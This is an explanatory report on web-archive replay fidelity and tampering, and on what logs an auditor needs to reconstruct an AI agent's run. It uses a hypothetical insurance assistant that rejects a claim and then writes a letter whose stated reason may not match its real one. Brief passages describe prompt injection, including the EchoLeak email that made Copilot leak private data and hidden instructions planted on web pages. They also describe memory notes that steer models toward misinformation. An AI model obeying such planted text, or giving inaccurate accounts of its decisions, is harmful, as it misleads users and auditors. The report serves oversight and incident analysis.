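Jawa leaves out much of this code in two stages. First, its crawler skips scripts whose addresses match a list of 45 rules, which the researchers wrote after examining the scripts on a million archived pages. One rule covers any file called `jquery.cookie.js`, which manages cookies, and another covers any address that contains the word "recaptcha". The crawler also uses EasyList, a public list that many ad blockers use. The rules apply only to scripts from other companies, because a site's own scripts usually check that an outside script has loaded before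 using it, and carry on if it hasn't.

Second, Jawa removes code that never runs. The crawler records which functions run as the page loads and which run when it triggers each click, hover and other event that the page responds to. It saves only those functions.

Jawa stored a corpus of a million page captures in 314 gigabytes, 41% less than the 535 gigabytes needed with the Internet Archive's methods. It discarded 84% of the JavaScript and kept all the images, stylesheets and HTML. It also crawled 39% faster, because each script it skipped would have requested other files. Goel and colleagues estimate that Jawa could save the Internet Archive 35 petabytes of storage.

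Discarding scripts according to the list of rules seems to have left the pages working. On 150 randomly chosen pages, the researchers tried by hand all 224 controls that ought to work in an archive, such as menus and image carousels, and every one worked. The rules had to be written carefully. When the researchers instead discarded all scripts from other companies, only 42% of the controls still worked.

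Jawa would also help with archived pages that have live news or sports scores. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) describes archived pages that keep requesting updates that nobody saved, and WS-DL notes that Jawa would remove the code that makes these requests.

Whether the storage saving is worthwhile depends on what the archive is for. A reader who wants to see an old article loses nothing, but a researcher who wants to know which companies were tracking its visitors needs the scripts that Jawa discards, and after a few years there will be no other copy. An archive that expects its pages to serve as evidence has good reason to pay for the extra storage.

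### Checking replay against capture

Rewriting can also damage a page whose files are all in the archive. In JavaScript, a variable declared with `let` between braces doesn't exist outside them. If a page's first script declares a variable with `let` and its second script uses it, the page works on the live web. Once pywb puts braces around the first script, as in the example above, the second script can't find the variable and stops with an error.

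Archives have lacked a good way to find such pages. Browsertrix's screenshot comparison gives false alarms because an animation or carousel makes the two screenshots differ even when nothing is wrong. Browser error messages are also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that 56% of the errors in their collection had no effect that a reader would notice, since many came from code for logins or traffic measurement. Other faults cause no error message, as when clicking the icon for Google's other services failed to open the menu on archived copies of Google's home page.

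Their tool, FidEx, compares what the scripts did during capture and replay. Each time, it records the size, position and style of every visible element, which together make up the layout. It also records every script action that changed the layout, along with the chain of function calls that led to it. FidEx then compares the two layouts element by element. An element passes if it looks the same in both, or if the same script actions produced it. If any element fails both tests, FidEx reports that the page has lost fidelity.

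Both tests are necessary because a page can meet only one and still pass. A carousel that shows its second picture at capture and its fourth at replay passes because the same code put both there. On Skype's site, a script waited ten seconds for a message and, if none came, used a fallback that produced the same appearance. This also passes, because the reader would see no difference even though different code ran.

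A carousel stuck on its first picture could pass the comparison because it may look right at that moment. To reduce this risk, FidEx waits until each timer and pending request on the page has run at least once, with a time limit for those that never finish. It also clicks and hovers over the page's controls, repeating the comparison after each interaction.

To test pywb, Zhu and colleagues chose five pages from each of 20,000 sites in a ranking of the million most popular. They first replayed these 100,000 pages three times through pywb's proxy mode, which leaves the scripts unaltered, and dropped any page that failed to match its capture. Failures at this stage have causes other than rewriting, such as a file the crawler missed or a type of connection that pywb doesn't support. This check removed about 17,000 pages, and they drew their sample of 80,000 from the remaining 83,000.

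With rewriting turned on, FidEx found a loss of fidelity on 12,019 of the 80,000 pages, or 15%. About two-thirds of these looked wrong, usually because images or text were missing or the styling was incorrect. The others looked right, but a menu or some other control had stopped working. The missing parts were often easy to see. On the median affected page they covered 48,000 pixels, roughly a 220-pixel square, and most were near the top left, where designers tend to put important things.

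The 15% counts only damage caused by rewriting. If 15% of all 83,000 pages would have failed, then about 29 of every 100 pages in the original sample failed at one of the two stages. This figure is rough because the first stage dropped a page if even one of three attempts produced a mismatch, and some of those mismatches will have been false alarms. Still, the chance that a modern page replays correctly in every detail is probably closer to 70% than to 85%.

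Two of the researchers inspected 100 pages flagged by each method. Between 8% and 9% of FidEx's reports were false alarms, compared with around 70% for the screenshot method. That method had flagged 55,392 of the 80,000 pages, so an archivist who relied on it would have to look through most of the collection to find the real faults. But among 100 pages that each method had passed as sound, the screenshot method had missed no faults, while FidEx had missed about four.

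FidEx also looks for the cause of each fault. If a script action took place at capture but not at replay, FidEx checks whether an error stopped the code responsible for it. On the Smithsonian's postal museum site, whose images load late, one of pywb's changes caused an error before the image-loading script could start, so the images were never requested even though they were in the archive. Where there is no error message, FidEx checks whether each function that the archive replaced still returns the right kind of value. It undoes any suspicious replacement and reloads the page to see whether the page improves. FidEx found the correct cause on 64% of the pages it reported.

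Four types of error, including the problem with braces and variables, accounted for more than 60% of the causes. Zhu and colleagues spent several months fixing all four with pywb's developers, and the share of pages with a loss of fidelity fell from 15% to 9%. Further progress will probably be slower. FidEx sorted the causes into groups, and 295 of the groups each affected five pages or fewer, so fixing any one of them would barely change the total.

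Zhu and colleagues also tested two collections they consider important to preserve, which fared slightly better than the general sample. FidEx found faults on 12% of 2,000 pages from the End of Term archive, which captures US federal websites every four years, and on 11% of 2,000 pages from an archive of art websites. In the archived copy of NASA's climate page, readers could see the tab about evidence but couldn't switch to the tabs about causes and effects.

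ReplayWeb.page had faults on 10% of another 2,000 pages, and more than half of its problems did not occur in pywb. An archivist who finds a broken page can therefore try a second program on the same WARC file before deciding that the capture has failed. This is especially useful for older captures, which lack the log FidEx needs of what the scripts did when the crawler first visited the page. Recording the log slows a crawler by about 5%, compared with 13% for taking screenshots.

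## Did the archived page ever exist as it is shown?

Even when rewriting works, the files that make up a replayed page may come from different days. The Wayback Machine labels a page with the date its crawler saved the HTML. The images, stylesheets and data files have their own capture dates, sometimes years earlier or later.

Libraries don't have this problem with books because, as *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) points out, a publisher puts the text and photographs together before the library buys a copy. A browser puts a web page together each time someone opens it, and adds the images only after it has started loading the page.

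The dates differ because a conventional crawler may save a page's HTML hours or days before it reaches the images in its queue. During replay, the browser requests each part with the page's date. If the archive has no copy from that moment, it redirects the browser to the nearest one, earlier or later.

Ainsworth (2015), in *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Composite Mementos*, describes a weather page captured on 9 December 2004. The text reports light drizzle, but the radar image beside it shows no clouds, because the crawler saved that image nine months later. The page has 128 embedded parts. The oldest is from October 2004 and the newest, a logo from an advertising server, is from January 2013.

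A page can be shown with parts from different times even when no crawler is involved. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, keeps every version of an article and of its images. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) found that it displayed old versions of a page with the current images, stylesheets and scripts, even though the right copies existed.

### What a second date can prove

A temporal violation is a combination of parts that never existed together on the live web. A long gap between capture dates makes a violation more likely but doesn't prove one. For example, a logo saved nine years after the page is still correct if it didn't change in between.

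Ainsworth and colleagues test for violations with the Last-Modified date, which many servers send with a file to show when it last changed. Suppose an archive captured a page on 9 December and one of its images on 12 December. If the image's Last-Modified date is 1 December, the image didn't change between the 1st and the 12th, so it existed in that form when the crawler saved the page. If the date is 11 December, the image changed after the page was captured, so nobody who visited on the 9th could have seen the saved version.

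An earlier capture is weaker evidence. An image saved on 5 December could have changed on the 7th, and the saved copy wouldn't show it. A missing Last-Modified date is a bad sign because servers usually omit it for content generated on request, which is likely to change often.

| When the archive saved the part | Last-Modified date | Category |
|---|---|---|
| At the same second as the page | Any or none | Prima facie coherent |
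| After the page | On or before the page's capture | Prima facie coherent |
| After the page | After the page's capture | Prima facie violative |
| After the page | None | Probably violative |
| Before the page | Any | Possibly coherent |
| Before the page | None | Probably violative |

"Prima facie" means that the evidence is sufficient unless something else contradicts it. If the archive has no copy of a part, that part's coherence is undefined.

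If an archive has copies of a part from before and after the page's capture, it can also compare their contents. Ainsworth and colleagues count the part as coherent if the copies are identical, even when the Last-Modified date is missing or too late. This takes more computing because the archive has to retrieve both copies, and it would miss a part that changed and then changed back.

The method depends on servers reporting accurate dates. Some put the current time on every reply, and others change a file without updating its date. The researchers consider both faults rare and say that servers much more often leave the date out.

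### How many pages pass

*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), by the same researchers, applied these categories to 82,425 archived pages. The pages referred to 1,623,127 embedded parts, of which the archives held about 82%. The researchers reassembled the pages using either a single archive or any of 15. They also tried two rules for choosing among copies of a part. One took the copy captured nearest in time to the page. The other preferred a copy whose Last-Modified date came before the page's capture and whose own capture came after it, even if another copy was nearer.

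At most 38.7% of the pages were coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. These figures don't show how many pages would mislead a reader, because an advertisement from the wrong month counts the same as a headline from the wrong month. The captures also predate the wide use of browser-based crawlers, which save a page's parts close together in time. But archives still use Heritrix for their largest crawls, so the problem remains.

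Drawing on several archives raised average completeness by 3.1 to 4.1% but lowered coherence. Coherence probably fell because archives crawl on different schedules, so a picture missing from one archive may be filled in with a copy from a distant date that conflicts with the rest of the page. Leaving the picture out would make the page less complete but couldn't create such a conflict.

### CNN's front page

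*Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which the wrong parts of the archived page were the news stories themselves. On 24 April 2015, CNN changed its front page so that the HTML still contained the top story, but a script fetched the sections below it from separate files. Heritrix doesn't run scripts, so it kept saving the HTML many times a day but almost never saved the section files.

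When a reader opens one of these captures, the script runs and requests the section files. The Wayback Machine has none from that day, so it supplies the nearest ones, and the script puts their headlines into the page under the date of the HTML. Between 24 April 2015 and 21 July 2016, almost 15,000 captures, about 84% of the total for that period, had second-level news more than two days off.

The gap reached 90 days on 8 October 2015, halfway between two saved copies of the section file. Captures from shortly before that day show news from 10 July, and captures from shortly after it show news from 6 January 2016. A reader who opens the page for 1 November 2015 therefore sees headlines from more than two months later.

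Sometimes the top story is wrong too. From September 2015, CNN's page occasionally also loaded the top story from a separate file, but the Wayback Machine's first copy of that file dates from 29 July 2016, during the week of the Democratic National Convention. In a sample of 600 captures from the ten months before that date, 45 displayed the same convention headline, "Fear is not strength".

Readers had no warning of the mismatch, because CNN's front page didn't display a date they could compare with the archive's label. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* (2017) had introduced a panel called "About this capture", which lists a page's images, scripts, stylesheets and frames with the time difference for each. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends the panel for checking the parts of a page. But when Weigle and colleagues examined it, the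 panel left out data files like CNN's. Including them might not have helped much, since a CNN page can have more than 200 embedded parts and few readers would know that one named `zone-manager.izl` contained the headlines.

Borrowing missing files from another collection can help if the copies were captured at the right time. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, keeps each customer's collection separate. The National Library of Medicine's collection on global health has captured CNN's front page since 2015 but didn't save a section file until June 2020. Another collection, which Graham set up just for CNN, has almost 13,000 of these files from 2016 to 2019, mostly captured within a day of the front page. Weigle and colleagues suggest letting other collections use these files.

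### Content from today's web

When rewriting misses a request, live leakage can introduce a much larger error, because the wrong part comes from the day the reader opens the page. Brunelle and colleagues call such a part a "zombie". The page has a gap if the original server no longer has the file, and otherwise shows current content under an old date.

The Wayback Machine also contacts the live web deliberately. When part of a page is missing during replay, it may try to save a copy from the original site, so opening an archived page can affect what later readers see. Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues observed such an attempt on a Portuguese radio station's page from 2010 (*Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests*, 2022). It failed because the images had gone from the live site too. If it had succeeded, the archive would have gained new copies, and the nearest-copy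 rule could have put them into the old page.

### Changing an old page from the present

Outsiders can also exploit these faults. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed that someone could change what readers saw on an archived page without breaking into the archive. They found a Reuters page from 2011 that still loaded a file from a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain, replaced a headline and a photograph with implausible ones for everyone who opened the page, and disabled the change once they had confirmed it worked.

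Usually only the owner of a domain that a page depends on can do this, and the researchers knew of no case outside their own tests. But a large share of archived pages, including some that lawyers and courts had cited, had at least one of the weaknesses they studied. Some pages were vulnerable because they requested content from the live web. Others lacked a part that the archive had not saved, so a copy made years later could fill the gap. In a dissertation that includes this work, Lerner found no apparent limit on how far the nearest copy could be from the requested date, so a request for a file from 1996 could return one from 2016.

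The Internet Archive responded quickly by adding the content security policy that later blocked stray requests in Berlin's tests. The timestamps panel followed within weeks. The panel can help an expert notice a part that someone added later, but it doesn't stop the archive from using that part. David Rosenthal argues in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) that the only defence against that kind of change is to reject copies from outside a short period around the page's own date.

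Eight years later, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) found in *The Power to Never Be Wrong* that the defences were still incomplete. They tested eight archives with their own websites, and at seven they could change how a captured page looked long after the capture. The exception was Archive.today, which removes scripts from the pages it captures. In the other seven, the stored snapshot stays the same, but code saved with it loads new content when someone opens the page, according to *Memories at risk* (2025), TU Braunschweig's press release about the study. Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's library, fixed the fault within weeks of hearing about it in April 2025. The Internet Archive was still considering the findings in mid-May.

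Kirchner and colleagues could also recognise the crawlers of all eight archives, so a site could send those crawlers a different page from the one it sends to people. An archive could then preserve every file accurately, with matching dates, and still show a page that no ordinary visitor saw.

The possibility of tampering also makes it easier to disown a genuine page. The American television host Joy-Ann Reid said that hackers had inserted offensive posts into archived copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of this, and journalists also found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's archive and on Archive.today. Rosenthal considers an attack unlikely because the intruder would have had to alter all three archives.

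### Near matches and visible gaps

Rosenthal advises lawyers to rely on the saved source files rather than the page a browser displays. This works well for an old page whose text is in its HTML, but it is harder for CNN's front page after November 2016, because scripts fetched every section and the HTML had at most about 15 words of ordinary text. A lawyer would have to find the data file behind each headline and check its date separately.

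An archive could also refuse to use copies saved too long before or after the page, though choosing the limit is difficult. Weigle and colleagues calculated that from May 2015 to July 2016, when the archive had few section files, a 48-hour limit would have removed CNN's second-level news from 14,178 of 17,017 captures. In the following six years, when the archive saved these files regularly, the same limit would have affected only 526 of 154,917 captures. A one-hour limit would have affected 95,009 of them, although many headlines stay up for longer than an hour.

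The allowed time gap between a page and its files should depend on the type of file. A stylesheet from the wrong year usually does no harm, and a page without one can be unreadable, but headlines, prices and radar images need a much stricter limit. The archive can't always tell these types of file apart automatically, because a site can rename its files at any time, as CNN did twice in this period.

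As with approximate matching of addresses, a near match in time can be worse evidence than an obvious gap. The Library of Congress's copy of CNN's front page from October 2015 is obviously incomplete, with the top story but no styling and none of the sections that scripts loaded. The Wayback Machine's copy from 1 November looks complete but contains headlines from January, which a reader could easily cite as November's news. A replayed AI run would mislead an auditor in the same way if it used today's version of an insurance policy because nobody had saved the version the assistant read.

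## What would a complete record of one AI run contain?

Suppose a customer tells an insurer that a storm drove rain through the roof and ruined a bedroom ceiling. The insurer's assistant, which uses a model hosted by an outside provider, sends the model the claim, standing instructions, a list of tools and a note saved from an earlier conversation. The model first calls a search tool, which returns two clauses from the policy. One covers sudden storm damage that the customer reports within 30 days, and the other excludes slow leaks. The model then requests a weather page, which shows only light rain in the customer's town that night. On its third call, it uses a payments tool to close the claim without payment. On its fourth, it writes a letter that attributes the damage to a slow leak and rejects the claim.

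Eight months later the customer complains, and an auditor asks why the assistant rejected the claim. By then the insurer may have revised the policy, the weather site may have changed its page, and the provider may have replaced the model. The model wrote the letter after closing the claim, so the auditor can't assume that the reason in the letter is the real one.

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The table lists what a complete record of this run would need, in roughly that order.

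| Item | Who has it | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Insurer, plus any text the provider adds | Whether a standing instruction decided the outcome |
| Tool definitions | Insurer, or the provider for tools it runs | Whether the assistant could have referred the claim to a person |
| Customer's claim | Insurer and customer | What the assistant had to decide |
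| Memory read and written | Insurer, or its memory supplier | Whether an old note affected this decision, and whether a new one will affect the next |
| Clock readings | Insurer | Which date the assistant used for the 30-day limit |
| Exact input to each model call | Insurer has the request, provider has the final version | What the model had received when it chose each step |
| Model requested and model reported | Insurer, though only the provider knows which weights ran | Which model made the decision |
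| Sampling settings | Insurer for those it set, provider for the rest | How random the model's choices were |
| Retrieved clauses | Insurer | Which version of the policy the model read |
| Weather page | Weather site, and the insurer if it saved the reply | Whether the page really reported light rain |
| Payments call and its result | Insurer and payments company | Whether the claim closed, and for how much |
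| Errors and retries | Insurer and payments company | Whether a failed request changed anything |
| Approvals | Insurer | Whether a person agreed to the rejection |
| Reasoning text | Provider | What the model wrote before each choice |
| Final letter | Insurer and customer | What the insurer told the customer |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that different items expose different faults. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the insurer's case, a system prompt that told the model to reject doubtful claims would be a system factor, and a weather page for the wrong town would be a contextual factor. The model misreading the clause about slow leaks would be a cognitive error, a term the paper uses without implying that the model has a human-like mind. The system prompt can reveal only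 system factors and the weather page only contextual ones, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

The fault may also lie outside the assistant. Kirgis and colleagues examined the full prompts, logs and expected answers from a test in which AI agents act as an airline's customer service staff. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, and the rest had ambiguous instructions or faults in the database or the grading. A reviewer who saw only the final results would have blamed the agents.

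### The exact input

A deployer, a company that uses an AI system, can save most of the items in the table if it controls its harness. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, software that does this for experiments on agents. TRACE runs the agents through Pi, an open-source harness. Before each model call, TRACE saves the complete context Pi has assembled, and then the request in the form sent to the provider. It also logs the system prompt, the tool definitions, each tool call, and any change to the files in the agent's workspace.

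TRACE starts each run in a fresh temporary folder. Pi normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine, but TRACE turns this off so that a researcher's settings can't affect the experiment. An insurer's harness might pick up stray files in the same way, and a log of only the customer's messages wouldn't show them. But TRACE is a research tool, and Hagar doesn't claim that it reproduces commercial products, whose harnesses often hide these details.

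Agent software already stores some of this information so that it can resume a conversation. *The Hidden Footprint (2026)* recorded 194 model calls across six agent frameworks and tried to rebuild the messages in each call from the frameworks' stored data. It succeeded every time, including the tool arguments and the order of the messages. But it rebuilt only the conversation, not the exact request, and it relied on the recorded requests to show where each call began and ended. One of the frameworks, Agno, sends the model only a limited window of past runs, so without those requests an auditor might assume that the model had received an early message that Agno had left out.

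As with Codex, even a perfect copy of the request may differ from what the model received. When a request to Claude includes tools, Anthropic builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the customer's own system prompt. The insurer has those three parts but not the prompt built from them. The customer's application runs what Anthropic calls client tools, but Anthropic itself runs server tools, such as web search. If the assistant used a server tool to find the weather page, the request to the weather site would not pass through the insurer's network, and the insurer would have only what Anthropic passed on.

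The model's name isn't reliable either, because a provider can change the model behind it. TRACE therefore records both the model that the researcher requested and the one that the provider reported using. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics (2026)* calls for recording all the settings of a run in the same way, both as requested and as resolved, with the defaults that the software filled in. For the insurer's assistant, the resolved settings might include a sampling temperature that nobody at the company had chosen. The insurer still can't check which weights ran, because the reported model name is only the provider's label.

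### Memory and dates

Hagar used TRACE to test how much a sentence in an agent's memory can change its answer. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. For each question, every model got the same ten search results. In some trials the agent's memory contained a sentence about the user, which the software placed in a hidden message just before the question. When the sentence named a publisher that the user liked, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. When the sentence described a user who distrusted the mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory.

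A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the memory's content. An auditor would therefore learn very little from a log entry showing only that the assistant had read its memory. If the saved note in the insurance case recorded that the customer had complained of damp the year before, it could easily have swayed the decision towards a slow leak. Hagar measured citations, not decisions about claims, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

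TRACE logs what happens to each memory entry across four stages: storage, selection for the current task, the wording in which the software presents it, and its place in the prompt. *Delivered, Not Used (2026)* describes a recorder that also links each remembered text to the model call that included it. Some memory systems write a new summary instead of returning a stored note. The recorder can then save the summary without recording which notes it came from, so the auditor can see what the model was given but not the basis for the summary.

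Dates usually reach a model as text, because the model has no clock. In Hagar's experiment, a short system prompt set the date to early October 2026. The insurer's harness might do the same, or it might check the 30-day limit in ordinary code and give the model only the result. In the second case, the clock reading would not appear in any prompt, so the insurer would have to log it separately. If the server's clock were set to a different time zone from the customer's, a claim sent late on the thirtieth day might count as a day late.

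### Actions and their effects

A complete record includes every attempt at a tool call, along with the tool's name and final reply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* points out that a command can report failure after it has changed something. Suppose the first request to the payments company timed out and the harness sent it again. The log might show one successful call, because software often groups repeated attempts. *NovaFabric*, for example, counts several network attempts as one logical call but keeps the individual attempts in its record. The auditor needs the record of both attempts to find out whether the first had already closed the claim.

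Ezell and colleagues recommend saving the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it. For the payments tool, this would include the status of the claim at each point. They also recommend recording any errors and their causes. Their example is a customer support agent that normally looks up a user's order history. Sometimes it reaches the limit on the number of lookups and gives generic advice instead. Without the error message, an investigator might conclude that the model never tried to look up the history.

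If one of the insurer's staff approved the rejection, the record should also show what that person saw. Someone who read only the draft letter couldn't have noticed that the weather page was for the wrong town.

The weather page is the item the insurer is most likely to lose, since it belongs to somebody else. It may also have contained instructions aimed at AI agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)* warns that manipulated text may exist only briefly, before or during a run, so a copy fetched during the audit could look harmless. The assistant therefore has to save the reply when it arrives. A digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text, takes less space, and NovaFabric saves one for some tool results unless the user chooses a fuller setting. A digest can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the page from it.

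In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, known as EchoLeak, and public notices described what had happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from those notices whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to find out.

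### The model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially useful because it often reveals a model's intentions before its actions do. In the insurance case, it might show that the model doubted the weather page or never considered the storm clause.

The insurer probably can't read the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that customers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They can request a summary written by a different model, but by default Anthropic's newer models return an empty field. As with Codex, the customer gets the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy to send back with the next request.

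An insurer could keep the encrypted copies for eight months, but they would be of limited use in an audit. Anthropic now returns an error unless each copy is sent back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Developers can instead choose to have the reasoning removed from an altered request. So an auditor who wanted to delete the note about damp and continue the run from the next step would have to do so without the model's earlier reasoning.

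Raw reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either, since research cited by Ezell and colleagues shows that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Asking the model to explain itself during the audit would be worse, because it would only produce new text after the decision had been made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes asking for such an explanation from examining the original run.

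### What remains after eight months

The provider once had several of the items that the insurer lacks, but it may not have kept them. By default, OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs of customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, and an insurer that handles private information might well ask for this. Some features, such as stored conversations, keep data until the customer deletes it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic also kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

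OpenAI's retention rules don't cover data that a customer's assistant sends to an outside service, so the payments company decides how long to keep its record of the exchange. By the time of the audit, the insurer's copy may well be the only one left.

### The numbers inside the model

All the items in the table are text, settings or files that exist outside the model. Between receiving its input and choosing a token, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for the next. In principle, a record of the run could include the activations too.

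Of all the activations, software most often keeps those in the key-value cache. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information those tokens receive from it. The software stores both so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

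Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, calculate the size of this cache for several models whose weights are public. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values, and each head uses 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value. A number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The cache for one token is therefore:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

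The cache for a run of 100,000 tokens would take about 33 gigabytes. Kfir and Kfir estimate roughly 4.5 bytes of text per token, so the text of the same run would take about 450 kilobytes, and the cache is more than 70,000 times larger. (*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall (2026)* gives 41.9 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens with the older Llama 3 70B, which fits the same formula.) An insurer that handled a thousand such runs a day would produce 33 terabytes of cache and less than half a gigabyte of text daily.

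Newer designs need less space. A model built like DeepSeek-V3 caches a compressed form of the keys and values, which takes 70,272 bytes per token, or about 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. But the cache is only part of what the model computes. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need (2026)* gives figures for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller Google model whose cache takes 139,264 bytes per token. The model computes those keys and values from another list of numbers, the residual stream, which takes 5,120 bytes per token at each layer. Saving the residual stream at all 34 layers would take 174,080 bytes per token, more than the cache, and would still leave out many other activations.

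An auditor may not need any of these numbers, because the model's weights and the tokens determine them. Kfir and Kfir point out that loading a saved cache and adding a question is mathematically the same as giving the model the full text and the question together. This holds only if the weights, the tokens and their positions are identical and the arithmetic is exact. The software that runs models can produce slightly different numbers each time, so they recommend testing whether the results agree within a tolerance. Their own design, a long-term memory for personal assistants, always keeps the text as the main record and uses the cache only to save computing time. If the model changes, the old cache is useless and the new model has to process the text again.

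Whether to store the activations depends on whether someone can run the same model again. If the weights are available and the computation repeats exactly, the activations can be recomputed when an auditor asks for them. If the weights are gone, saved activations are of little use, because no other model can continue from them and there is nothing to check them against. Storing them makes the most sense when the weights survive but a second run might differ slightly from the first. The saved activations would then show what the model computed in the original run, which could matter if the decision was close.

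Web archives similarly saved a page's scripts and the server's replies instead of the browser's memory. An insurer that uses an open-weight model could do the same by keeping the weights with the text, but one that uses a hosted model has neither the weights nor the activations. OpenAI may store the keys and values briefly to speed up repeated requests, but it deletes them within 24 hours.

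## How do recorders for AI agents work, and what does a successful replay show?

The insurer can save every message its assistant exchanges with the hosted model and with outside tools, but not what happens inside the model. Several programs now record these messages and replay them to the agent's own code. The model itself doesn't run during a replay, which limits what a successful replay can show.

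### Recording the traffic

agrepl, an open-source recorder, works much like a crawler that saves a browser's traffic through a proxy. The user types `agrepl record --` in front of the command that starts the agent, and agrepl's proxy copies each request and reply into a local file. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so agrepl generates a security certificate on the user's machine that lets the proxy decrypt it. Because the proxy handles traffic and not code, agrepl can record an agent written in any programming language.

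To replay the run, agrepl runs the same command again with no access to the outside network. For each request the agent's code sends, the proxy computes a matching key, finds the saved exchange with that key and returns its reply. As with web replay through a proxy, the saved messages don't need rewriting.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports 250 replays of five workloads with a replay fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. The median time per step fell by 98.3%, largely because the replays did not run a model. A fidelity of 1.0 therefore means that the agent received the saved answers. According to agrepl's *Why Local-First?*, the software eliminates the model's variability "by caching responses", so the score would be the same even if the model answered the same prompt differently each time.

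The result is still useful because it shows the saved exchanges were enough for all five workloads to finish offline. If the insurer's assistant replayed this well, an auditor could watch the harness assemble each prompt, receive the saved reply and call the payments tool. That would show whether the harness had carried out the model's decision correctly, but not whether the model would reject the claim again.

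In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replaced the model with a simple program that always gives the same reply, and their recorder reproduced six small agent runs identically 20 times. They caution that this test validates the replay mechanism and doesn't measure how well the recorder works with a real model.

### NovaFabric's capsule and its replay modes

NovaFabric mostly records from inside the agent's process, which doesn't require decrypting any traffic. When the user starts a Python agent with `nova capture`, the software attaches to the libraries the agent uses to call OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also covers common web libraries and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. For agents in other languages, *NovaFabric* describes proxies that receive requests directly, and it permanently rules out agrepl's method of intercepting encrypted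 connections.

Each run produces a capsule, a folder of ordinary files. Separate files hold the model calls, the tool calls, a description of the software environment, and a policy that limits replay. NovaFabric can rebuild its databases from the capsules, much as a web archive can rebuild its index from WARC files. If recording fails partway through, the agent carries on by default and a file in the capsule records the problem. An insurer would probably prefer this to leaving customers without an answer, but it means a capsule can have gaps.

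NovaFabric has five replay modes, and only the last two in this table run the agent's code.

| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record |
| Semantic | Scores the similarity of recorded responses by wording, not meaning |
| Exact | Checks whether the run qualifies for a byte-exact re-run, without attempting one |
| Mocked | Runs the agent's command again with saved replies from models and MCP tools |
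| Intervention (experimental) | Does the same after substituting one saved event |

In mocked mode, any divergence ends the replay with an error, whether the agent makes a request with no saved reply or never requests a reply that was saved. Ordinary web replay doesn't check for unused replies, so if an archived page fails to request one of its images, nobody finds out without a tool like FidEx. In the insurer's case, the auditor would learn from an unused reply from the payments company that the harness had taken a different path from the original run.

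*NovaFabric* contains no new measurements of how often mocked replay succeeds. A companion paper evaluated an earlier release, but the developer has since changed mocked replay to also return saved tool results. The developer lists a new evaluation as future work.

### Matching a request to its saved reply

The simplest way to match replies to requests is by order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives an example that could come from the insurer's own software, in which an agent reads a submission and then a policy. If a new version of the agent reads the policy first, its work is unaffected, but a replay by order would answer the request for the policy with the submission, and the test would fail. The paper recommends matching on the parameters of each call instead.

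Chawla and Koul's recorder, Chronicle, counts calls separately for each model or tool, so the third call to a model gets that model's third saved reply. An extra or missing call stops the replay, but Chronicle doesn't detect when calls to different tools switch order. ActiveGraph, the software described in *The Log is the Agent*, has a stricter rule. Its fingerprint of a model request covers the system prompt, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. SymTrace, the strictest of these recorders, checks both the position of a request and its content (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Repair or Resample?*).

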